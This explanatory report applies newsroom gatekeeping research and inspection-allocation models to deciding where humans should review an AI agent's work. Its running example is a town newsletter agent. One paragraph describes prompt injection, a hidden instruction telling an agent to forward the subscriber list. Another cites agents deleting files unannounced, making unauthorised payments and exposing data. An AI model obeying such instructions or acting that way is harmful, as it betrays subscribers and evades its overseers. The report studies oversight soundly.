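# Where human review of an automated pipeline prevents the most harm: lessons from newsrooms for AI agents

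## The stages of an automated pipeline and where a person can check it

An automated pipeline is a chain of steps that takes in material, transforms it and releases a text or an action. Examples include the software some news agencies use to turn company earnings into short articles, and an AI agent that reads and pays invoices. Few people who run a pipeline watch every step, but they can choose what goes in, check the product before it is released, or repair the damage afterwards. Journalists call these jobs selection, editing and correction. Newsrooms have done them for generations, researchers have studied them for decades, and several publishers that automated their work have made public mistakes because one of the jobs was missing. That record is relevant to people who supervise AI agents, because they cannot check everything an agent does and have to decide where to look.

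In this report, a gate is a point in the pipeline where someone can let an item through, change it or stop it. Journalism research borrowed the term from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Release is the moment the item takes effect, such as when a newspaper publishes an article, a server sends a message or a computer runs a command.

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which Zhu and Cai (2026) call the harness in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. The harness holds the model's instructions and memory, the list of tools the model may use, the passwords for those tools, and any point at which the agent must stop and ask a person. Zhu and Cai distinguish agents from chatbots because agents' outputs change something outside the conversation, such as a database, a file or someone's inbox. Oversight depends at least as much on the harness as on the model,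 since the harness contains most of the points where a person can check the agent's work. Whoever configures it decides whether the agent pauses before sending an email and what the reviewer sees when it does.

### A newsletter, step by step

Suppose a residents' association in a small town sets up an agent to write a newsletter from the documents the council publishes. These are agendas, minutes, budget papers, planning applications and notices of road closures, and hardly anyone reads them. The agent goes through them each week, writes about 1,200 words and emails the newsletter to 3,000 residents on Friday morning. One volunteer looks after the agent, and she has an hour a week for it.

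She begins by choosing sources. She lets the agent read the council's website and the county's road notices, but not the town's Facebook group, where rumours are common. This stage is selection, and news editors do the same when they decide which wire services to pay for and which press releases to ignore. If the volunteer stops there and the agent's output goes to residents unreviewed, the arrangement is input-only curation.

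Next, the agent writes a short plan: lead with the council's decision on the library, follow with parking charges and two planning applications, leave out the allotments committee, and send to the full mailing list at eight on Friday. The volunteer can then do a plan review, reading the plan and changing it before any work begins.

The agent then writes a draft, taking many small actions as it works, such as downloading a PDF, running a search or saving a file. The volunteer can set the harness to ask her permission for each action, which is action approval. Once the draft is written, she can also edit it as a newspaper editor would, by reading and correcting it.

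Sending a newsletter is the release stage of its pipeline. A request for permission to send comes at the same point as an editor's last read, so the two are easy to confuse. A volunteer who clicks "yes" on a prompt to email the newsletter to 3,000 people has approved sending it, but she has edited it only if she read it carefully enough to find something wrong.

The stage after release is correction. If a resident writes in about a mistake, the association can send a second email, much as a newspaper prints a correction. With agents, correction may also mean restoring a deleted file or cancelling a booking.

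| Step in the newsletter | What a person can do there | Newsroom counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Selection: admit or exclude documents and websites | Choosing wire services, tips and press releases |
| Planning | Plan review: approve or change the intended steps | No exact one; approving a story pitch comes closest |
| Single actions, up to the send command | Action approval: allow or refuse each one | None in ordinary practice |
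| Finished draft | Editing: read and repair before release | Editing |
| After sending | Correction: repair the text or undo the action | Printed or online correction |

### Plans and story pitches

Plan review has no exact newsroom equivalent because the volunteer is judging what the agent intends to do, before it has produced anything. The closest is a story pitch, in which a reporter tells an editor what she would like to write and the editor agrees, refuses, or agrees on condition that she gets the developer's side. A few minutes of this can save days of wasted work, and plan review has the same benefit. If the agent is about to skip an important committee, or to email the council's press office along with the subscribers, the volunteer can fix that in ten seconds. Adding the committee after the draft is finished would mean rewriting, and the email to the press office couldn't be undone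 after it went out on Friday morning.

People who rely on an agent's plan instead of checking its work are acting much like an editor who prints a story unread because the pitch was good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight, cite evidence that experienced software developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. But an agent can revise its plan partway through, and its written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions. Even an agent that follows the approved plan exactly can write a false sentence under a heading the reviewer agreed to.

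### Errors that arrive and errors that the pipeline adds

Suppose a clerk misplaces a decimal point, and the council's budget paper puts the resurfacing of Mill Road at £1.2 million instead of £120,000. The agent copies the number correctly, and 3,000 residents read it. This is a source error, meaning it was already in the material when it entered the pipeline.

Now suppose the minutes are correct. The council was due to decide whether to close the library but postponed the decision until May. The pipeline then writes in the newsletter that the library will close in May. This is a generation error, because the pipeline introduced the mistake while working from accurate material.

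Each kind of error needs a different check. Comparing the draft with the budget paper will never expose the Mill Road error, because the two figures agree. Catching it takes a second source, or a reader who knows roughly what a road costs. Anyone who compares the draft with the minutes can easily catch the library mistake, but it doesn't exist yet when the volunteer chooses sources on Monday or when the plan is reviewed. Good sources may make such mistakes rarer, since clear minutes are presumably easier to summarise than muddled ones, but vetting sources cannot reveal the mistakes that still occur.

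Errors in source documents can be deliberate. Someone could hide an instruction in a planning objection telling any AI system that reads it to forward the subscriber list to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, and Zhu and Cai warn that it can redirect the interface an agent uses for its legitimate work. The attack enters with the documents but does its harm when the agent acts, so a volunteer who read only the draft newsletter might see nothing wrong.

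Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that reviewing outputs is not enough to catch agents' errors reliably, and that people need to supervise agents while they run. Their argument is stronger for an agent with many tools than for one that only writes. If the newsletter agent can only produce a draft, an editor can review everything it does by reading that draft. If it can also manage the subscriber list, delete files and answer residents' emails, an editor who sees only the draft will miss errors in those other tasks.

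### How reviewers miss what is in front of them

The detection rate at a gate is the share of errors present there that the reviewer catches. If a draft contains five mistakes and the volunteer finds three, her rate for that draft is 60 percent. The rate excludes errors introduced later, so someone who vets sources can have a perfect detection rate and the library story can still be published with errors.

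Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, lowers the rate. Mitchell and colleagues list shortcuts that earlier studies found users taking, such as treating fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign that a text was accurate. They also describe anchoring, in which people agree with a system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. That would be a reason for the volunteer to skim the minutes before she opens the draft.

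Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many items, nearly all of them harmless. If an agent asks forty times a week whether it may download a PDF, the volunteer gets used to clicking "yes" and may then approve a request to send the newsletter to the wrong list. Mitchell and colleagues report that users of real agents already approve prompt after prompt so that the work can continue.

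A slower effect is that operators lose the skill and background knowledge needed to step in as a system does more by itself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues now apply it to agents. A volunteer who used to read the council papers herself would probably have questioned the figure of £1.2 million for Mill Road, but she may not after two years of reading only the newsletter.

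### Why the position of a check matters

With only an hour a week, the volunteer has to choose which gates to check. If the council publishes 300 pages in a busy week, reading them all at two minutes a page takes ten hours. The draft takes perhaps six minutes to read, but if it contains forty factual statements and each takes two minutes to trace to its document, checking it properly takes eighty minutes. That leaves no time for the record of the agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues write that this record can include the model's written reasoning, the tools it selects and its exchanges with other modules, and they argue that agents produce this material faster than people can meaningfully review it.

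The newsletter is a small job by current standards. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can handle by how long a skilled person would need. Its main figure, the "50% time horizon", is the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

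METR explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could therefore give a reviewer two working days' worth of skilled human labour within one day, and the work would fail about as often as it succeeded.

METR has measured agents mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can score. A town newsletter has no automatic scorer, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. The exact number of hours is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent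 in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean anything from about 7 hours to about 37, though the volunteer's difficulty would be much the same at either end.

### What a correction cannot undo

The comparison with journalism is weakest after release. A newspaper that prints a wrong date can publish a correction, and although some readers will miss it, the error usually changes nothing else. An agent's mistakes can do damage that a correction won't repair. The failures Mitchell and colleagues list include deleting files without telling anyone, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data.

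How much this matters depends on what the agent has permission to do. Zhu and Cai describe a range of delegated authority, from recommending, through reversible action under approval, to changing things directly. The newsletter agent could give the volunteer a draft to send herself, queue the email so that she can cancel it until Friday morning, or send it on its own. The same mistake about the library could occur in all three cases, but if the agent sends the email directly, the volunteer first hears of the mistake from residents. Zhu and Cai distinguish people like these residents from those who run a system, because they bear the consequences without having delegated anything, and they need their own way to complain and get a remedy.

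Some agent actions are easier to reverse than publication. If the agent overwrites a file and the association keeps earlier versions, the volunteer can restore the old one, but she cannot undo 3,000 people having read that their library is closing. If the agent pastes the whole subscriber list into the newsletter's visible address line, every recipient gets every other recipient's email address. The volunteer can apologise in a second email but cannot retrieve the addresses, so the only useful check would have been one before the newsletter went out.

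## What gatekeeping theory says about selection, editing and correction

Gatekeeping theory, a branch of journalism research, explains how a very large supply of information shrinks to the small amount people read or watch. It grew out of research on food habits. In 1942 a team directed by Lewin interviewed 107 housewives in a midwestern American town about what their families ate and why. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, Lewin set out an idea that journalism researchers later adopted.

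Lewin reasoned that families eat most of what reaches the table, so the useful question is how food gets there. It travels through channels, such as the shop, the garden, home canning and deliveries to the door, and each channel has several steps. At each step, a person Lewin called the gatekeeper lets the food through or stops it. In all the groups he studied, the wife controlled every channel except the garden, so anyone who hoped to change a family's diet had to start with her.

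People rule out a lot of food without making a decision, because they don't think of it as food. It never occurs to American shoppers to buy live grasshoppers, for example, and one farm girl in Iowa refused cottage cheese because she thought of it as something for the pigs. People choosing sources for a pipeline also leave out options without considering them. The volunteer in the newsletter example preferred the council's website to the town's Facebook group, but she could only choose among sources she had thought of.

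Lewin also described what happens after something passes a gate. A high price discourages a housewife from buying a good piece of meat, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her determined not to waste it. He gave this as an illustration and did not measure the effect. If the same holds for pipelines, an editor who has paid for a data feed, or a supervisor who has approved a long and costly plan, will be reluctant to throw out the result, so the early commitment would weaken the final check.

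Shoemaker and Vos (2009), in *Gatekeeping Theory*, trace the first link between gatekeeping and communication to a paper by Lewin, published posthumously in 1947. Lewin thought that news items moved through a group much as food moved through a household. He also allowed that impartial rules, rather than a person, could control a gate. A list of permitted websites in an agent's harness is a gate of that kind.

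### Mr. Gates and his rejected stories

David Manning White, a former research assistant of Lewin's, applied the idea to a newspaper. *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964; first published in 1950) describes a week in the work of one wire editor, whom White called Mr. Gates. Wire editors chose and edited the national and international stories that news agencies sent to local papers. Mr. Gates was in his forties, had about 25 years' experience, and worked for a morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000. He received copy from the Associated Press (AP), United Press and International News Service.

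For a week in February 1949 he threw his rejected stories into a box beside his desk instead of the wastebasket. At one o'clock, with his pages finished, he went through the box and wrote on each story why he had turned it down, if he could remember. This took him up to two hours a night.

About 12,400 column inches of agency copy arrived that week, and Mr. Gates printed 1,297, roughly a tenth. White's table lists 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories. In 423 cases, Mr. Gates thought the story wasn't worth reporting because it was dull, trivial, "B.S." or, in one case, "He's too Red". The other 910 reasons were mostly about choosing among stories he might have used. He was waiting for a later version, the event was too far away or, in 640 cases, he had run out of room. Stories that arrived late in the evening were less likely to be printed because the pages were filling up.

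White concluded that selection was "highly subjective". His figures only partly support this, since nearly half the reasons concerned space, and all of them were one man's account of his decisions, written down hours later. None of the reasons was that Mr. Gates had checked a story and found it to be wrong. When White asked what tests he applied, Mr. Gates named clarity, conciseness and angle.

### Editors who took what the wire sent

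A few years later, *Across the Desk* (Gieber, 1956) studied 16 wire editors at afternoon papers in Wisconsin that used only the AP. Gieber interviewed the editors, watched them work and compared what the agency sent with what they printed. Together the papers used 51 percent of the AP's items in his sample, and one used 69 percent. Several editors told him their main problem was getting enough copy to the printers. Gieber called them passive and concluded that the AP was the real selector.

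They did very little editing. Eleven of the 16 trusted the AP to follow its own style and barely read copy for mistakes. Most shortened stories by cutting paragraphs from the bottom. All relied on the AP for accuracy to some degree, and most admitted that errors were likely. Nearly all blamed lack of time.

One of Gieber's findings comes close to a detection rate, although he gives no percentage. Most of the editors said they worked for "family" newspapers, which had a policy against salacious crime stories. Spotting such a story should be one of the easiest checks an editor makes, much easier than spotting a wrong figure in a budget story, because it takes no second source or research. Yet objectionable stories often got through because nobody had time to police the copy, and Gieber's audit of the printed pages confirmed that they had been published.

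Some of these desks were already partly automated. Eleven editors handled Teletypesetter tape, a punched paper strip that drove a typesetting machine directly, and ten of them said it made their job easier because they no longer had to check for style. This saved labour, but it also removed one reason for editors to read the copy. Gieber wrote that "the automaton has not yet taken over the wire desk," though he thought selection had already become mechanical.

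His results and White's are closer than they look. Mr. Gates could compare three agencies' versions of an event, while the Wisconsin editors had only one version to use or leave out. Fifteen of the 16 told Gieber that they knew politics only from what they read and could not judge whether the AP covered it adequately. Gieber found little sign that the editors' own opinions affected what they chose, but their newspapers' politics sometimes affected how they handled stories. One editor rejected stories about Democrats because of his paper's policy, and six others followed their papers' outlook and gave Republicans better display. But most of what Gieber saw resulted from deadlines, space and the supply of copy.

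Later researchers followed Gieber more than White on this. *The roots of a sociology of news* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) contrasts White's interest in one editor's personal reasons with Warren Breed's 1955 study of how news organisations teach reporters to follow policy. By the time Dimmick published *The Gate Keeper* in 1974, researchers had widened their focus from the biases of individual editors to the organisations they worked in.

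In 1969 another researcher, Bass, divided newsroom work into two roles. As Wallace (2017) explains in *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping*, "news gatherers" find information and write it up as a news item, and "news processors" prepare that item for publication. The same person can do both. The difference matters for accuracy because a gatherer can ring the council or visit Mill Road, while a processor has only the text. Someone who reviews an agent's draft is usually a processor. Unless she opens the source documents herself, she can judge little more than whether the draft is consistent and fits what she already knows.

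### Two decks of stories

When editors print agency stories in roughly the same proportions as they receive them, they may be following the agencies, or both may have the same idea of news. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They gave 46 newspaper and television editors in Ohio two decks of cards, each with the opening paragraphs of 98 stories, and asked them to pick 21 stories from each deck.

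One deck held 14 stories in each of seven categories. The other had roughly the mix that a wire service normally sent, from 5 stories about labour to 24 about international affairs. The researchers used newsworthiness ratings from five journalism staff at Ohio State University to make the decks comparable. An editor with a firm idea of the right mix of news ought to have chosen a similar mix from both.

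| Category | Share of choices from the even deck (each category was 14.3% of the cards) | Share of cards in the lopsided deck | Share of choices from the lopsided deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
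| International | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

The editors' choices changed with the deck. Political stories made up less than a tenth of their picks from the even deck and more than a fifth from the lopsided one, while accidents and disasters fell from about a fifth to 7 percent. Overall, the mix they chose from one deck did not predict the mix they chose from the other. In the lopsided deck, the correlation between the number of stories supplied in a category and the number chosen was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match.

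Whitney and Becker took this as evidence that the wire's proportions act as a cue to editors. That may be too strong, because seven categories are very few data points and an editor who picked cards at random would also reproduce the deck's mix on average. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that most of the editors' preferences were too weak to offset a skewed supply. International news was the exception. Editors chose it least from the even deck, and they still took far less of it than the lopsided deck offered.

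A selector sees only what an earlier gate let through, and usually does little to compensate for what is missing. If the council stops publishing the minutes of its audit committee, the volunteer will read a draft newsletter with no audit news, and nothing in it will look wrong. The agent is another gate between her and the documents, since it cuts 300 pages to 1,200 words before she sees anything. White could study the stories Mr. Gates rejected because they were all in a box, but an agent keeps no record of what it left out unless whoever configures the harness tells it to list the omissions.

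### Gates that change what passes through them

In the early studies, gatekeepers mostly accepted or rejected items. Shoemaker and Vos argue that this is too narrow, because gatekeeping also includes changing the items that are admitted. Drawing on Lewin's kitchen example, they point out that a cook chops the vegetables and fries or bakes the potatoes before they reach the table. One of their definitions, quoted in *Rationalisation of the news* (Simon, 2025), lists selecting, writing, editing, positioning, scheduling, repeating and "otherwise massaging information to become news".

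The wider definition allows for generation errors. An editor who only accepts or refuses stories can mislead readers by what she leaves out, but one who rewrites can also put a false sentence into a true story. Human editors make such errors too. The Wisconsin editors who cut from the bottom could easily have removed a paragraph that qualified the one above it, and most of them admitted to Gieber that they cared more about whether a headline fitted the space than about what it meant.

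Almost every step in a pipeline built on a language model rewrites something. Older accounts of gatekeeping describe a series of people who each accept or reject an item, so it's hard to find a step in them where the newsletter's mistake about the library could have happened.

Even the wider definition does not include correction. Every activity it lists is a way of preparing the news or putting it out again.

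### Gates inside software

Wallace distinguishes four kinds of online gatekeeper: journalists, amateurs, professionals who publish on behalf of an organisation, and algorithms. He divides the work of each into an input stage (what information they can get), a throughput stage (what they select and how they process it) and an output stage (where they can publish). One gatekeeper's output is often another's input, so online news doesn't pass through the gates in a single sequence. For example, a news site may pick up a Facebook post, and its article may then circulate on Twitter.

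Selection is harder now than it was for Mr. Gates, who knew that his copy came from three agencies. A person who approves a website as a source may be approving the output of someone else's automated pipeline, including generation errors that count as source errors in her own.

Wallace wrote in 2017 that algorithms rarely created news items themselves. Simon later interviewed 143 people at 34 publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany, between June 2021 and January 2024, and found AI at every stage of gatekeeping, from finding stories to distributing them. Publishers used it to transcribe, translate and summarise, and increasingly to draft. Most of his interviewees said their organisations wanted to automate repetitive, labour-intensive work.

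He argues that some control over the news is moving from journalists to AI systems, and therefore to technology companies and the managers who decide what to install. His interviews are good evidence of where newsrooms used AI, but they can't establish how often it made mistakes, and he says its effects were hard to quantify. He also looked for publishers already using AI, so the sample probably overstates how common it was. The systems have improved a great deal since he finished.

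*Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Voinea, 2025) reviews about 80 works and argues that a model's training data and the goal its developers set for it act as even earlier gates, because both influence which facts and angles the model emphasises. On this view, power over the news shifts towards the people who design and configure the software. Voinea calls parts of his framework provisional or speculative, and not all the evidence he reviews suggests a major change. One study he cites found that Google News mostly recommended the same mainstream outlets to different users.

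If he is right about training data, an AI pipeline has a gate before the choice of sources. The volunteer decides which documents the agent reads, but she had no part in teaching the model which stories usually lead a local newsletter. The agent might always put parking charges above a change to the council's borrowing limit, and she wouldn't discover this by vetting documents. To find out, she could read the budget papers herself one week and compare her choice of lead with the agent's.

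### Readers as the last gate

In Westley and MacLean's 1957 model of mass communication, as Shoemaker and Vos describe it, readers can send feedback to the news organisation or directly to the source of the information. Correction fits into this feedback, since a resident who spots the library mistake can write to the newsletter or to the council.

Gieber's interviews suggest that this worked poorly on the wire desks of the 1950s. Most of the editors had no clear picture of their readers, and only four were active in civic life. "I don't give a damn for the public," one told him. He found the same passivity when he repeated the study in Indiana.

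Besides writing letters, readers can now share stories, rate them and dispute them in public, which some researchers call secondary gatekeeping. Wallace gives the example of Reddit, where one person's vote has little effect but a large number of votes can make an article prominent. This doesn't necessarily favour accuracy, because a vote or share counts the same whether the reader believes a mistake or is pointing it out. One resident may share the newsletter because she is furious that the library is closing, which spreads the mistake, while her neighbour, who went to the meeting, may share it to point out that the council postponed the decision.

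A gatekeeper can also block outside warnings about the reliability of the news he receives, though the evidence here is a single case. During the week of White's study, the three news agencies that supplied Mr. Gates were sending many stories about the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. An American cardinal, Samuel Stritch, complained that the agencies weren't giving the sources of their daily reports, and said they should make clear that American correspondents at the trial were working under restrictions. All three agencies carried his complaint. Mr. Gates gave the trial plenty of space that week but rejected all three versions of the complaint, two of them as propaganda. White thought he resented the criticism of the agencies.

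### How little the theory measures accuracy

Gatekeeping researchers studied which news gets through and seldom asked whether it was true. White measured column inches. Gieber counted items and sorted them into categories, and his evidence on accuracy is mostly what editors admitted to him. Whitney and Becker put some fictionalised stories among their cards but did not test whether editors could tell them from real ones, which editors could hardly have done from an opening paragraph alone.

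The gap remained when researchers began studying software. In *Algorithms and Journalism*, Zamith and Haim (2020) wrote that researchers had shown how algorithms affect the writing and distribution of news, but knew far less about how they affect the checking of claims.

Selecting fewer stories does not by itself make the selection more accurate. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 stories, 50 of which contain a mistake, and an editor prints the 100 she finds most interesting. If interest has nothing to do with accuracy, about five of those will contain a mistake, the same one in twenty as before. Readers see fewer mistakes only because they see fewer stories. To lower the rate, the editor has to select on something related to accuracy, such as an agency's record. The classic gatekeeping studies don't measure how much that helps. Surveys that check published stories for errors are a better source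 on that question.

### Three predictions about automated pipelines

What the theory does offer is a set of expectations about where errors will survive, and evidence on actual errors can test them.

**Selection cannot remove errors that a later step adds.** This is almost true by logic, as the library mistake showed, but how much it matters needs testing. If pipelines almost never distort accurate sources, the prediction is true but unimportant, and vetting only the inputs would be good enough for most purposes. If they distort them regularly, publishers who vet their sources very carefully but release the output without reading it should keep making mistakes that are not in those sources.

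**Reviewers at a later gate inherit the framing set at earlier ones.** People who review a draft will probably be better at fixing what is in it than at noticing what is missing, and will probably leave its lead and emphasis mostly unchanged. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of editors the same documents with differently slanted drafts, then comparing the versions they approve. The Ohio editors' resistance to international news suggests there will be exceptions. Reviewers who already have a settled view of what matters may be able to override the draft's framing, and reading some of the source material first is one way to form such a view.

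**Correction depends on someone outside noticing the error.** After the pipeline releases an item as finished, usually only a person who knows something the pipeline didn't use will discover a mistake in it. Corrections should therefore cluster around mistakes that a knowledgeable reader is bound to see, such as her own name misspelled, and should be rare where nobody can check the item against what they know. A customer who gets the wrong invoice from an agent will probably complain, but a file that an agent deleted by mistake may go unmissed for months. If operators found most of their released errors themselves, through audits or by rereading the logs, that would be good evidence against this prediction.

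## Calculating what a check at each stage is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the position of a check can matter and which facts about a pipeline determine this. Suppose the residents' association publishes twenty short items a week, or 1,000 in a year of fifty issues, and no item contains more than one error. These numbers are made up for illustration.

- *a*, the number of source errors, is 20.
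- *b*, the number of generation errors, is 50.
- *p*, the share of source errors that the volunteer catches when she checks material at entry, is 0.7.
- *q*, the share of generation errors that she catches when she reads finished items before release, is 0.5.
- *r*, the share of source errors that she catches in that same reading, is 0.2.

Entry review removes *ap* = 20 × 0.7 = 14 errors. Output review removes *bq + ar* = 25 + 4 = 29. If she does both, only 6 source errors reach the second check, where she catches another 1.2 on average. Together, the two checks remove 14 + 25 + 1.2 = 40.2 of the 70 errors.

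Correction comes after some of the harm has happened. Suppose she and her readers eventually find half of the 70 errors, after those errors have done 60 percent of their harm. Correcting these 35 errors prevents the remaining 40 percent of their harm, which is worth as much as stopping 14 errors before release.

Input-only curation can remove at most *a*/(*a* + *b*) of all errors, unless good sources also lead the pipeline itself to make fewer errors, as clear minutes might. In this example the limit is 20/70, or about 29 percent, and only a perfect reviewer would reach it. With *p* at 0.7, the volunteer removes 20 percent. To match output review, better sources would also have to prevent 15 of the 50 generation errors.

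### Why a source error is harder to catch later

The example sets *r* well below *p* because a finished item hides where its facts came from. Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with a chain of four AI agents that turned company filings into financial reports. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output and asked a language model to flag suspicious claims at each stage. The model caught 72.0 percent of the planted errors after the first agent and 50.9 percent after the fourth. By then, the agents might have turned a wrong cost figure into a percentage rise, and then into a confident sentence about the company's prospects.

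That decline is much smaller than the drop from 0.7 to 0.2 in the example. If *r* were 0.5, output review would remove 35 errors instead of 29. But the checker in the experiment was looking for implausible numbers. A volunteer who compares drafts with their sources will miss copied errors like the Mill Road figure, so a low *r* seems reasonable for her.

Singh and Pawar also compared checks at every handoff between agents with a single check at the end. With checks at every handoff, 16.2 percent of the planted errors survived, compared with 58.4 percent with the end check and 60.7 percent with no checks. The end check could only detect errors, because no agent came after it to repair them. A human editor can repair the errors she finds, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of a human editor.

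It also planted errors only at the start. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) put faults into every step of more than 100 agent workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came next, and those in the middle did the least because later steps often corrected them. When the budget is limited, they therefore give priority to checking the last step, then the first. The checkers in both experiments were machines, but the results are consistent with each other. An early check is good at catching early errors, and a pipeline that also makes errors at the end needs a check there too.

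### What reverses the ranking

Output review removes more errors than entry review whenever *bq* is greater than *a*(*p* − *r*). If *r* is always 0.4 times *q*, so that a careless reader misses more of both kinds of error, output review removes 58*q* errors and beats entry review's 14 only when *q* is above about 0.24. An editor who skims and catches one generation error in five would therefore remove fewer errors than one who vets the sources.

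A better model can also reverse the ranking. With the original rates, the two checks remove the same number of errors when the pipeline adds 20 errors per 1,000 items instead of 50. The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checking models had more trouble detecting wrong answers from stronger models, which contained fewer self-contradictions and other surface errors. If the same holds for people, an upgrade that halves *b* to 25 might also lower *q* to, say, 0.35. Output review would then remove 12.75 errors, slightly fewer than entry review.

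Time matters as much as detection. If checking an item takes one minute at entry and three before release, entry review removes 14 errors per 1,000 minutes and output review only 9.7. (Three minutes is too short to trace every statement to its document, which is one reason for setting *q* at only a half.)

The volunteer can do much better if a program selects the items she reads. Suppose it compares each draft with its source and flags a fifth of the items. The flagged items contain 80 percent of the generation errors but only 20 percent of the source errors, the same share expected from a random fifth, because the program can't detect when a source is wrong. Reading those 200 items takes 600 minutes and removes 40 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 20.8 errors.

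| Check | Errors removed, out of 70 | Minutes | Errors removed per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry review of every item | 14 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Output review of every item | 29 | 3,000 | 9.7 |
| Both | 40.2 | 4,000 | 10.1 |
| Output review of flagged items only | 20.8 | 600 | 34.7 |

An hour a week for fifty weeks is 3,000 minutes. If she spent it all on output review, she would remove 29 errors. She would remove almost 38 if she instead vetted every source, read every flagged item, and used the remaining 1,400 minutes to check randomly chosen unflagged items. The gain depends on the screen being as good as assumed, and on her reading flagged items at least as carefully as others. She also needs some of those random checks to find out what the screen misses.

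### Errors that do unequal harm

So far every error has counted the same, but a false report that the library is closing does more harm than a misspelled street name. Entry review removes half as many errors as output review, but it would prevent more harm if each source error did more than two and a half times the harm of a generation error. A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak the subscriber list could easily do that much harm.

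The items most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by multiplying its chance of being wrong, how easily a reviewer could repair it and how much the error matters, then dividing by the cost of review. In a test with 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking by the chance of error alone sent the reviewer nearly as many wrong answers as ranking by the full score, but it led to about 43 repairs, compared with about 102 for the full score.

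The repairs were simulated, and despite the gain, ranking by the full score left more severe errors unreviewed because many of them were hard to repair. It also excluded from review every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. The test gave no credit for withholding an answer, but an editor who can't fix a doubtful story can still leave it out, so severe errors should rank higher in an editor's queue than they did here.

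Reversibility changes the value of correction most of all. In the example, correction would be worth more than output review if errors did less than about 17 percent of their harm before someone found them. That could be true of an overwritten file with a saved earlier version, but correction is worth nothing for exposed email addresses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar. It adds that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and roll back its work.

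### Second readers and spoiled copy

If the volunteer finds 25 of the 50 generation errors, a second reader with the same detection rate would find 12.5 of the remaining 25 on average, provided the two readers' mistakes were unrelated. If both overlook the same errors, the second reader finds no new ones.

The evidence suggests that AI reviewers' errors overlap a lot. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models that checked answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when its origin was hidden. A theorem in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows that errors in a blind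 spot shared by all the reviewers will survive however many reviewers there are. Catching those errors takes something new, such as another source of evidence or a person with different expertise. For the newsletter, a neighbour who went to the council meeting would be a better second reader than another copy of the model that wrote the draft.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Of the 1,000 items, 930 start without an error. If the volunteer introduces a mistake into 1 percent of those while editing, she adds 9.3 errors and her net gain falls from 29 to 19.7. At about 1.6 percent she does no better than entry review, and at just over 3 percent her net gain is zero.

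Automated checks have this problem too. Ro and colleagues found that excessive or misapplied checking sometimes lowered accuracy. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, reports checked at every handoff had an average quality score of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports checked only at the end. The checks rejected a correct value only once in 266 interventions, but in 87 cases the next agent deleted the incorrect number without adding the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

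### How factories place their inspectors

Manufacturers have long had to decide where on a production line to inspect, and operations researchers have worked on the problem since the 1960s. The classic paper is Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964). They looked for the plan with the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap, choosing both where to inspect and what share of items to inspect at each point. They proved that the cheapest plan always belongs to a small subset of the possible plans, and searched that subset by dynamic programming, which breaks a long chain of decisions into a series of smaller ones.

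*The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) found that, under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or nothing. Intuitively, if all items cost the same to inspect and are equally likely to be defective, a check worth making on one is worth making on all.

The newsletter fits this framework if the association decides how many minutes of the volunteer's time it is worth spending to prevent one released error, and she can work as long as that value justifies. If we leave the screen aside, she should check nothing when preventing an error is worth less than about 71 minutes. Between 71 and 115 minutes, entry review alone is best, and above 115 she should do both reviews. Output review alone is never the best plan, because whenever its three minutes per item are worth spending, the one-minute entry check is worth adding.

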